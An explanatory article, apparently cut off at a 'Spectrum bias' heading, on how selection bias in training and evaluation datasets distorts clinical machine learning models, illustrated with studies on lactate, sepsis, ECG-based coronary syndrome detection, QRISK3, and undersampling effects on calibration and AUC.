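# Selection bias in AI training and evaluation datasets: how it distorts results, how it is measured and how it is corrected

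## What does selection bias mean for a dataset?

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases someone wants to draw conclusions about, caused by how cases got into the dataset. It affects both the training and the evaluation of a machine learning model. Developers usually test a model on the same kind of cases it learned from, so the test can miss errors that the bias caused.

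A simple example is the blood test for lactate, which can build up for several reasons, including a shortage of oxygen in the body's tissues. Ba and Song (2026), in *Association of early lactate with 365-day all-cause mortality in critically ill patients*, asked whether an early lactate value helps to predict which stroke patients in intensive care will die within a year. Of the 2,001 eligible patients in a Boston hospital's records, 859 had a lactate result, and the prediction models used only those patients. They were much sicker than the untested patients: 85.9% were on a ventilator, compared with 27.0% of the untested, and 73.8% had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared with 29.7%. Within a year, 33.3% of the tested patients and 29.2% of the untested had died.

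Stricter data requirements can widen the gap. *Dynamic prognostic prediction in sepsis using longitudinal blood gas trajectories* (Zong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) required repeated values of eight blood-gas and related measurements from each patient's first week, which reduced the sample from 22,656 sepsis patients to 1,378. Of the patients who remained, 26.6% died in hospital, compared with 14.6% of those excluded.

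### Target population, sample and loss

The target population is the people or cases on which someone means to use the model. A sample is biased only relative to a target population. If a hospital planned to score only those stroke patients whose doctors had already ordered a lactate test, Ba and Song's 859 patients would be a reasonable sample. If it planned to test and score every stroke patient in intensive care, the target would be all 2,001 patients, and the same 859 would be a poor sample. Zong and colleagues interpret their own results narrowly, as predictions for patients who have had enough repeated tests.

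From here on, X stands for the inputs, the information the model receives about a case, such as age, blood pressure or a lactate value. Y is the outcome, for instance 1 if the patient died within a year and 0 if not. The selection indicator S equals 1 if a case is in the usable data and 0 if it is not. The selection probability is the chance that a case with given characteristics is included.

A loss is a number for how bad a single prediction is; the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is the average over a population. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, states the problem as a mismatch between two such averages. For a model h, the developer wants a small value of

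E[ loss(h(X), Y) ],

but the data give access only to

E[ loss(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ],

the average over the selected cases. The two differ whenever the model does better on one side of the selection than on the other. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a model is wrong for 10% of tested patients and 30% of untested ones, and that 43% of patients get the test, as in the stroke data. Its true error rate is 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 30%, or about 21%. The developer sees 10%.

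Holding back part of the data as a test set does not help with selection bias, because randomly splitting a selected sample produces two selected samples. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, a study of respiratory infections, randomly split 21,395 cases into training and test sets that matched closely on all seven characteristics compared. The study left out 2,161 samples because laboratories had run only some of the tests, and these differed systematically from the samples it kept.

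Two performance measures, AUC and calibration, recur throughout the literature. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of death of 30% will die. The calibration slope, a common summary, is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. Ba and Song report an AUC of 0.755 and a slope of 0.86 for the model with lactate. Both figures describe tested patients and may not hold for the 1,142 who were not tested.

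### Three kinds of missingness

The harm from selection depends on why cases are missing. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness, and a shop that mails a questionnaire to its customers can illustrate all three.

- **Missing completely at random.** The post office loses a sack of replies. Inclusion has nothing to do with X or Y, and the remaining replies are a smaller but fair sample.
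- **Missing at random.** Older customers reply more often, the shop knows everyone's age, and among customers of the same age replying has nothing to do with satisfaction. Inclusion depends only on recorded variables, so it is unrelated to the outcome once these are known. The name is unfortunate, since the replies as a whole are anything but a random sample.
- **Missing not at random.** Unhappy customers throw the form away. Inclusion still depends on the outcome, or on unrecorded causes of it, after the recorded variables are taken into account.

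Zadrozny also lists a case where selection depends only on the outcome. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) classes this as selection not at random, which fits the definition above. This form is comparatively mild because it changes how common each outcome is but leaves the cases within each outcome representative.

Most corrections assume that data are missing at random. Zadrozny argues that this is the most important case in practice and at least more realistic than assuming no bias. The assumption requires X to contain every variable that both influenced selection and predicts the outcome. It fails, for example, if doctors order a test partly because a patient looks grey, nobody records that, and looking grey also predicts the outcome. If the outcomes of the excluded cases are unknown, researchers cannot check the assumption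 from the dataset alone, because the check requires those outcomes.

The assumption matters because of what it preserves. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X).

When selection depends on X alone, the last two terms are equal and cancel. The outcome probability for a given input is then the same in the data as in the target population, and only the mix of inputs differs. This is called covariate shift. In *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024) point out that under selection the target population contains the sampled one, whereas covariate shift also covers a move to a different population, such as another hospital's patients.

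Covariate shift can still produce misleading results. For example, if a model makes more mistakes on older people and the dataset includes few of them, its average error looks too low. Data missing not at random cause a more serious problem, because the terms no longer cancel and selection changes the relation between X and Y. If inclusion in the dataset is a collider (a variable with two or more causes), selection can even create a relation that does not exist in the population.

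### Missing cases and missing outcomes

Sometimes a dataset lacks only the outcome for some people. Researchers call this selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone records. Corbin and colleagues, for example, trained models to predict the results of three common laboratory tests (haematocrit, troponin and sodium), using patients for whom doctors had ordered the test. A hospital has plenty of information about its other patients, but not their test results. The same problem arises with blocked heart arteries, which doctors can confirm only by an invasive examination. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, had heart tracings from emergency patients who underwent the examination and from many who did not. Because the inputs are available for both groups, researchers can at least compare the groups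 and estimate selection probabilities.

A dataset may contain no sign that whole cases are missing from it. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, reviewed 180 public datasets of medical images. In the 117 that gave enough information about age, children made up 4,558 of 489,743 patients, just under 1%. Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in seven US health systems, though the comparison is rough because that figure counts examinations, not patients. Erdman and colleagues also trained models to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays, then tested them on healthy children from a separate Vietnamese collection. Among children under 11, the younger the child, the more often the models raised a false alarm. Young children's hearts are large relative to their chests, and the mostly adult data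 gave the models few examples to learn this from.

The stroke study falls between these situations. The database holds the untested patients' records, including their deaths, but a model that requires a lactate value cannot use them, so these patients are excluded entirely. Ba and Song could describe the excluded patients only because the database still held their records.

### Where selection enters

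Selection bias can enter a dataset at several stages, starting with the eligibility rules. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, found two studies that had excluded "more complex" or "higher risk" patients, leaving those whose stays are probably easiest to predict. Bias can also enter when people volunteer, as they did for the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Clinicians then decide whom to test, and some patients are lost to follow-up before anyone learns their outcome. Analysts delete incomplete records, though this doesn't always visibly distort the data. In *Machine learning-based early detection of abnormal heart rate in critically ill patients*, deletion removed about a fifth of patients, mostly because their ethnicity was missing, yet the outcome was about as common among them (21.1%) as among those retained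 (19.6%). For language models, developers filter the training text, and benchmark makers choose the test questions.

### What selection bias is not

Sampling error, the accidental difference between a random sample and its population, shrinks as the sample grows, but selection bias may not. Zadrozny demonstrated this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data and then testing on everyone. As the biased training set grew, error fell for a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest boundary between two classes, but the gap to the same method trained on unbiased data did not close. Error rose for naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of one another within each class. Logistic regression, which models P(Y | X) directly, drew closer to its counterpart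 trained on unbiased data. A dataset's large size is therefore no evidence that it is free of selection bias, and a large biased dataset can mislead more than a small one because it produces narrow margins of error around an incorrect estimate.

Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than the other, which can happen without selection bias. If 1% of a population has a disease, a random sample will be imbalanced too. The common remedy is to assemble equal numbers of sick and healthy people, but this selects people by outcome. A model trained on that dataset will predict probabilities of disease that are too high for the real population unless someone adjusts them.

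Wrong labels are also a separate problem from selection bias. A radiologist who misreads a scan gives the wrong label Y to a case that belongs in the dataset. Papers on language models sometimes use "selection bias" for a model's tendency to favour certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions, such as option A, regardless of the options' content. This tendency is unrelated to how cases enter a dataset.

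### History and prevalence

Several fields studied selection bias separately. Medical researchers call one form of it verification bias, the error in a diagnostic test's estimated accuracy when only some patients have the definitive examination. Schubert and colleagues cite papers on it by Ransohoff and Feinstein from 1978 and by Begg and Greenes from 1983. Economists encountered selection bias in surveys, where people choose whether to answer. In 1979, James Heckman used an estimate of each person's chance of selection to correct a linear regression. In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift and proposed weighting each training case by how common its inputs are in the target population relative to the training data. Zadrozny introduced the selection indicator to machine learning in 2004.

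Applied medical research has been slow to address selection bias. Chauhan and colleagues searched PubMed for articles on risk prediction with machine learning and found 14,023. Adding "selection bias" or "participant bias" to the search left 138, and only three of those discussed the problem and offered a solution. Each solution was specific to its study.

In *State of abdominal CT datasets*, Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal CT scans and rated the risk of bias in the 22 that had at least 100 public cases. They found 15 at high risk of selection bias, but only five at high risk from poor labelling. They judged selection bias only by whether the cases without the disease covered the range of healthy people and look-alike conditions that a doctor would meet, so the count says little about other ways of leaving people out. About half of the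 47,049 scans in the 45 collections had come from earlier collections. One hospital's choice of patients can therefore affect several datasets that appear to be independent.

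## How can selection change the relation between inputs and outcomes?

The effect of selection on the relation between X and Y depends on whether cases with the same inputs but different outcomes had the same chance of entering the data. The Bayes' rule formula from the previous section makes this precise. It follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y, S = 1 | X) / P(S = 1 | X).

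The numerator is the chance that a case with inputs X has outcome Y and also enters the data. That equals P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y), so

P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) × P(S = 1 | X, Y) / P(S = 1 | X).

The last two terms compare the selection probability of cases with outcome Y to the average selection probability of all cases with the same inputs. If ill 60-year-olds are twice as likely to be in the data as the average 60-year-old, illness at 60 will look twice as common as it is.

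For a yes-or-no outcome the formula is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Dividing the formula for Y = 1 by the formula for Y = 0 removes P(S = 1 | X):

odds(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = odds(Y = 1 | X) × r(X),

where r(X) = P(S = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | X, Y = 0).

The selection ratio r(X) is how many times more likely an ill person is to enter the data than a well person with the same inputs X. If selection depends only on X, r is 1 for every X and the data show the true relation between inputs and outcomes. If selection depends only on the outcome Y, r is the same for every X, so the odds of illness are always wrong by the same factor. If selection depends on both, r can vary with X, which changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) classifies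 the selection of medical images in the same way.

### Selection on inputs alone

Castro and colleagues give the example of a collection of photographed skin lesions with biopsy results. Doctors take a biopsy only if the lesion looks suspicious under magnification, so the collection contains too few harmless-looking lesions. If the decision to take a biopsy depends only on what the image shows, the probability of cancer for a given image is the same as among skin lesions in general. That probability can differ if doctors also consider something the image doesn't show, such as a patient's report that the mole had bled.

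Selection can lead to a wrong model even when the relation between inputs and outcomes in the data is correct. Suppose that the risk of death is lowest at normal body temperature and rises in both directions. A hospital's dataset has the correct risk at every temperature, but it contains many feverish patients and few very cold ones. If a logistic regression uses temperature as its only input, its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as temperature increases. On this dataset it will rise, so the model will predict the lowest risk for the coldest patients, whose risk is actually high. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as the problem of an over-constrained model, which may fit well only in some regions of the inputs. Selection determines which regions the model fits well.

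Shimodaira's 2000 analysis of covariate shift covered two situations. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relation, ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable) finds it, given enough data. Otherwise, it finds the best approximation for the training cases. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that this approximation can differ drastically from the best model for the target population.

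Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger result for models of the right form. For a broad class of them, no other method improves on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Its excess loss in the target population shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training cases and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely cases from the selected data and from the target population would determine the parameters. The expression is large when predictions in the target population rely on parameters that the selected data barely determine. Selection on X therefore costs precision even when it causes no lasting error. For models of the wrong form, Ge and colleagues found that ordinary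 maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice, and that giving more weight to the kinds of case the data lack is optimal in certain worst cases.

They also argue that today's large models are flexible enough to approximate the right form. That is plausible where data are plentiful, but a flexible model can take almost any shape where it has no training cases. Castro and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees its performance there.

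### Selection on the outcome alone

When r is constant, its effect on a logistic regression is easy to calculate. If the true relation is

log odds(Y = 1 | X) = β₀ + β₁X,

the relation in the selected data is

log odds(Y = 1 | X, S = 1) = (β₀ + log r) + β₁X.

Only the intercept changes, so every prediction shifts by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The model still ranks people in the same order and its AUC stays the same, but its probabilities are wrong.

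Balancing a dataset with a rare outcome is selection of this kind. In random undersampling, developers discard cases with the common outcome until both outcomes are equally frequent. If 4% of people have a disease, this keeps every ill person and one in 24 of the well, so r is 24 and the predicted log odds should be too high by log 24, or 3.18. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) trained models on ten clinical datasets with and without such balancing, then tested them on data with the original mix of outcomes. They measured miscalibration with the calibration intercept, which is 0 for a model whose predictions are right on average and negative for one whose predictions are too high.

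In six of the ten datasets, at least one model's intercept moved by almost exactly the amount that the formula implies:

| Outcome and model | Share of cases with the outcome | Expected shift | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.22 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.11 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.17 |
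| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.74 |
| Elevated ketones in type 1 diabetes, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.66 |

The formula did poorly on the other four. In three of them, the model was already miscalibrated before undersampling. In the fourth, on low blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, the better-calibrated model shifted by only −0.90, while the formula implies −2.24. Undersampling barely changed how most models ranked patients. Its typical effect on the AUC was −0.004, which is within the range of chance. But the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65 for cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes, and rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for low blood sugar in intensive care.

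A developer who knows r can undo the shift by subtracting log r from the predicted log odds. Many developers instead use Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's predictions. Phelps (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, points out that Platt scaling was not designed to correct this shift. It may work if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on the full data. Otherwise, Phelps recommends fitting a flexible curve to the log odds of the predictions.

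Selection on the outcome also preserves the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness in one group divided by the odds in another, because r multiplies both. It does not generally preserve the risk ratio, which is one group's risk divided by the other's. With r = 24, risks of 1% and 2% become about 20% and 33%, so a doubling of risk looks like an increase of about 70%. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) states that risk ratios are preserved too, but this is true of its example only because the two diseases in it are unrelated. The general formula in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the risk ratio usually changes.

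### Colliders and selection on both

If X and Y both affect selection, then S is a collider, and looking only at cases with S = 1 can create an association between X and Y. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin damage, which can come from sunlight or from a genetic predisposition. Even if the two causes are unrelated in the population, people with damaged skin who have had little sun are more likely to have the predisposition, since something must have caused the damage.

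Berkson (1946) described the problem in hospital records in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, and medical researchers still call it Berkson's bias. The usual example is diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder, either of which can put a person in hospital. A hospital patient without diabetes must be there for some other reason, and an inflamed gallbladder is one possibility. Gallbladder disease is therefore more common among the patients without diabetes, even if the two conditions are unrelated. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* attributes the bias to the absence of people with mild diabetes and a healthy gallbladder, who rarely go to hospital.

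Selection can create a strong association between two unrelated conditions. Weiskopf and colleagues invented a population of 10,000 patients in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated, so the risk ratio is 1.0. Among the 1,427 who attend a rheumatology clinic, the ratio is 0.11, so gout appears to protect people from rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers can make this mistake without restricting their data to the clinic. If they require a laboratory test of joint fluid to confirm gout, most of the remaining patients will be clinic patients, because rheumatologists perform most of those tests.

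Selection can cause bias even when the outcome does not directly affect which cases are selected. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) argues that many biases in epidemiology, including those from badly chosen comparison groups and patients dropping out of studies, share a structure in which selection depends on both the exposure or one of its causes and the outcome or one of its causes. For example, doctors decide whether to order a test before they know the diagnosis, but they respond to symptoms and risk factors related to it.

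Selection on both X and Y does not always distort the odds ratio, however. Suppose that being a graduate doubles a person's chance of answering a survey and being ill halves it, and that for ill graduates the two effects simply multiply. Then r is one half for graduates and non-graduates alike, and only the intercept shifts. The odds ratio changes when the effects do not multiply. Gkatzionis and colleagues write the selection probability as

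log P(S = 1 | X, Y) = δ₀ + δ₁X + δ₂Y + δ₃XY

and prove that the odds ratio among the selected equals the true odds ratio times exp(δ₃). The interaction δ₃ measures how far the effects depart from multiplying.

Gkatzionis and colleagues checked this on a British study that recruited pregnant women in the early 1990s and followed their families. A child's sex is settled at conception, so the mother's education should not predict it. In the full sample it did not, with a logistic coefficient of −0.018, well within chance. When the children were 20, 22.0% of the sons and 35.9% of the daughters answered a questionnaire, and children of more educated mothers were more likely to answer. Among those who answered, the coefficient was 0.116, as if each step up in a mother's qualifications raised the odds of having had a son by 12%. This shift of 0.134 nearly equaled the estimated interaction between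 sex and education in their effect on response, which was 0.133. All six of the mothers' traits examined predicted who answered, but only education and smoking showed clear evidence of an interaction and a clear distortion. Knowing that two variables both affect selection is therefore not enough to predict the size of the bias.

### An example with 1,000 people

Selection can also make a useless input appear to predict the outcome, with the apparent relation running in opposite directions inside and outside the data. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have an abnormal result on a quick examination (X = 1) and half do not (X = 0). In each half 20% are ill, so X does not help predict illness. Doctors then order a definitive test for 80% of the people with X = 1. Among those with X = 0, they test 80% of the ill, whose symptoms worry the doctors, and 10% of the well.

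| | People | Ill | Tested | Ill among tested | Untested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| X = 0 | 500 | 100 | 120 | 80 (67%) | 380 | 20 (5%) |

For people with X = 1, r is 1, so the risk in the data equals the true risk. For people with X = 0, r is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Their true odds of illness are 0.25, so the odds among the tested are 2, or a probability of 67%. In this group, 20% of the ill and 90% of the well go untested, so the ratio for the untested is 0.2 / 0.9 and their probability of illness is 5%.

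A model trained on the tested people will associate X = 0 with higher risk. Its AUC is 0.69 among tested people, which looks like moderate skill, but 0.50 in the whole population. Among untested people it is 0.34, worse than guessing, because in that group people with X = 1 are at higher risk. More data from tested people would not reveal the mistake.

### Disease that the input cannot show

Schubert and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to models that analyse electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. They study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms produce a recognisable tracing, but others can leave the tracing normal. Doctors confirm blocked arteries by catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. They choose patients for it partly on the basis of symptoms and blood tests that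 are not among the model's inputs.

The argument splits the disease into a part Y_R that the tracing can reveal and a part Y_U that it cannot. In the population, Y_U is equally common whatever the tracing looks like. Let a(x) be the chance of catheterisation for a patient with tracing x who has the hidden disease, and b(x) the chance for a patient with the same tracing who does not. Then

odds of Y_U among the tested = population odds × a(x) / b(x),

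odds of Y_U among the untested = population odds × (1 − a(x)) / (1 − b(x)).

If a tracing is alarming, doctors test nearly everyone, whether or not there is another reason for concern. If it looks normal, they test few patients without another reason for concern and a much larger share of those with one. Tested patients with normal tracings therefore have an unusually high rate of hidden disease, and untested patients with normal tracings have an unusually low one. A model trained on tested patients learns to treat a normal tracing as a warning sign. It ranks normal tracings as riskier than alarming ones whenever the extra hidden disease behind normal tracings exceeds the extra visible disease behind alarming ones.

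Schubert and colleagues first simulated this with a single input x between 0 and 1. The chance of visible disease rose with x from 5% to 35%. A clinical sign unavailable to the model appeared in 90% of patients with hidden disease and 10% of the others. Patients with the sign had a 90% chance of being tested. For patients without it, the chance rose with x from 5% to 90%. In the main setting, hidden disease made up 70% of all cases. Given these numbers, the total risk is about 75% at x = 0 and 56% at x = 1 among tested patients, and about 14% and 56% among untested patients.

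The simulation gradually shifted testing from random selection to this policy and used AUC to measure how well risk scores derived from tested patients ranked untested ones. Mild selection raised the AUC slightly because it removed hidden cases from the untested group. As testing became more targeted, the AUC fell below 0.5 and ended at 0.38. Under fully targeted testing, the AUC was below 0.5 when hidden disease made up more than about 35 to 40% of cases. The scores were the exact risks among tested patients, calculated from the known probabilities, so small samples and poor fitting cannot explain the failure. A score for visible disease alone stayed informative throughout.

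The real tracings came from emergency patients at a US hospital. Schubert and colleagues further trained three existing electrocardiogram models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The AUCs were 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

These two sets of figures use different outcomes. Nobody knows whether the untested patients had blocked arteries, so the study scored the models on whether those patients had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days. The fall in AUC therefore combines a change of patients with a change of outcome, and the figures cannot show how much of it selection caused. These events are an imperfect substitute for the diagnosis, since many missed cases never lead to an event and some events have other causes. Among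 the untested patients, those with higher scores tended to have fewer serious events. The result was similar for deaths, with AUCs of 0.387 to 0.442.

In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied the diagnosis that the models learned to predict. They trained models on tracings from about 13,600 patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries examined, and then applied them to the US patients. This time they scored both groups on 30-day events, which removes the mismatch in outcomes.

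| Diagnosis used for training | AUC for that diagnosis, Chongqing | AUC for events, catheterised US patients | AUC for events, untested US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the typical tracing (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that tracing (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
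| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Unstable angina is reduced blood flow without detectable damage to the heart muscle, and it is the form of acute coronary syndrome most likely to show no sign in the input. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had an event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The model for any acute coronary syndrome mixed the two patterns, with events common at both low and high scores and an AUC close to chance.

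This contrast fits the argument, with some qualifications. The unstable-angina model already had an AUC below 0.5 among catheterised patients, so about half of its shortfall was present before untested patients were included. Events may also mean different things in the two groups, because catheterised patients often receive treatment. The Chongqing training data could also explain the reversal, since none of the tracings labelled unstable angina carried a heart-attack diagnosis, but about 23% of the others did. A model could therefore do fairly well by treating signs of a heart attack as evidence against unstable angina, and it would then give low scores to people in danger. Heart attacks without the typical tracing are a partial exception to the theory. Schubert and colleagues had grouped them with unstable angina as potentially hard to see, yet the model for these heart attacks kept an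 AUC of 0.680.

They also tested, in the simulation, whether weighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones would prevent the reversal. Weights calculated from x alone left the AUC unchanged at 0.378. The 1,000-person example shows why, since all 120 tested people with X = 0 would receive the same weight and the share who are ill would stay at 80 out of 120. Weights based on the true selection probabilities would count each of those ill people 1.25 times and each well person 10 times, which gives 100 ill and 400 well, the correct 20%. In the simulation, weights based on the true selection probabilities, which took the clinical sign into account, raised the AUC to 0.638.

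Training on visible disease alone, without weights, also gave 0.638, but the model's probabilities were less accurate because they left out the hidden cases. Both remedies require information that a hospital's dataset may not contain. Weighting needs a record of what led doctors to test, and training on visible disease needs labels that distinguish visible from hidden disease.

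## How does selection distort a model's measured performance?

A test set can record every outcome correctly and still give a misleading performance figure, because the figure is an average over whichever cases the test set contains. Suppose that a model is right for 95% of the people in group A and 70% of the people in group B. If 90% of the test cases come from group A, the measured accuracy is

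0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

If half of the target population belongs to each group, the model's accuracy there is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%.

A developer who holds back a random fifth of this dataset for testing will miss the problem, because group A makes up about 90% of both parts. Cross-validation, which repeats the split until every case has served as a test case, misses it for the same reason. With 10,000 test cases, the margin of error around 92.5% is only about half a percentage point, so the true figure of 82.5% falls far outside it.

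The wrong mix of groups can also make the worse of two models look better. A second model that is right for 88% of people in both groups would score lower than the first on this test set (88% against 92.5%) but higher in the population (88% against 82.5%). Selection can also make a model look worse than it is. If 90% of the test cases came from group B, the first model's measured accuracy would be 72.5%, ten points below its accuracy in the population.

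### The spread of cases and the AUC

Accuracy changes in this example because the model makes more mistakes in one group. The AUC can change even when a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right for everyone. For example, suppose 10%, 50% and 90% of people have the outcome in three groups of equal size, and a model scores each person with their group's rate. With 100 people per group, 150 have the outcome and 150 do not, so there are 22,500 ways to pair a person who has the outcome with one who does not. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 17,100 of these pairs, and the scores are tied in 4,300. Ties count half, so the AUC is 19,250 / 22,500, or about 0.86.

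| Groups in the test set | Share with the outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 0.86 |
| Without the middle group | 50% | 0.90 |
| Without the lowest group | 70% | 0.74 |
| Middle group only | 50% | 0.50 |

Removing the middle group raises the AUC because it leaves mostly people who are easy to tell apart. Removing the lowest group lowers it because that takes away 90 of the 150 people without the outcome, who were the easiest to rank correctly. In the middle group alone, everyone has the same score, so the model ranks them no better than chance. Selection can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on which cases are missing. The share of people with the outcome does not explain these changes, since it is 50% in three of the four rows.

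QRISK3, a model that British doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, shows a similar effect. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built it from the records of patients aged 25 to 84. Age is the strongest predictor of these diseases, so much of the model's apparent skill comes from ranking old people above young ones. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested it on 494,865 women and measured the C-statistic, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time. It was 0.863 across all ages but lower within every age band: 0.765 at 25 to 44, 0.708 at 45 to 64, 0.641 at 65 to 74 and 0.613 at 75 to 84. The decline from band to band needs a further explanation, which may be that the model's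 other inputs predict less well in old age.

A study that recruits a narrower range of ages should therefore find a lower AUC for the same model. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* (Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues, 2026) tested QRISK3 and two other heart-risk models on UK Biobank volunteers, most of whom were between 40 and 69 when they joined. The AUCs were 0.71 to 0.75 for women and 0.68 to 0.69 for men. The models also overestimated risk, particularly for older people. A narrower range of ages cannot cause that error in a model that is accurate at every age. The error may have occurred because people who volunteer tend to be healthy or, for QRISK3, because the model does not account for deaths from other causes.

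### Outcome frequency, precision and calibration

Doctors and developers often want a yes-or-no answer, so they flag everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves alone. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If p is the outcome's frequency,

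precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

A test with 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a precision of 96% if 40% of people are ill, but 78% if 10% are ill. Sensitivity is calculated only from ill people and specificity only from well people, and the AUC summarises the two over all thresholds. These three measures therefore stay the same if a dataset contains a higher proportion of ill people, provided that its ill people are typical of ill people in general and its well people of well people.

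*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes two ways settings can differ, which affect calibration and the AUC differently. Case mix is the medical term for the kinds of patient a clinic or dataset contains. If only the frequency of the outcome differs, the AUC stays the same and calibration changes, as it did after undersampling. If only the mix of inputs differs, the AUC usually changes, but a model that is perfectly calibrated for the original patients stays so, as long as the new setting contains no kinds of patient absent from the old one. The three-group example is the second type. Removing the lowest group raises the outcome rate from 50% to 70%, yet every predicted probability is still correct.

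Van Amsterdam argues that diagnosis tends to fit the first description, because a disease causes its symptoms, and that prognosis tends to fit the second, because present characteristics influence the future outcome. If so, a diagnostic model's AUC should vary less from place to place than a prognostic model's. Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 published retests of heart-disease models by calculating how much the AUC's margin above 0.5 had changed, relative to the original study. The variance of this change was about eight times larger for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the retests concerned diagnostic models, and van Amsterdam could not test half of the theory because the data contained no measurements of calibration.

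The theory implies that if a model's AUC and calibration both hold steady in a new hospital, the most likely reason is that the new patients resemble the original ones, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would perform elsewhere. A change in one measure but not the other is better evidence of robustness.

Real settings often differ in both respects at once. *Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for detecting chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women, developed on a US sample in which 9.8% had the disease. Among women who came to a Chinese hospital because of symptoms, 17.1% had it. In this group, the AUC was 0.693, and the disease was 2.76 times as common as the model predicted. The average predicted risk was therefore about 6% (17.1% divided by 2.76), lower than the disease's frequency in the US sample, so the hospital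 patients' recorded inputs did not identify them as a high-risk group. Their decision to seek care may have carried information that the model lacked, although differences between the countries could also have contributed. At the threshold chosen in the US, the model found only 36.9% of the hospital's cases.

### Spectrum bias

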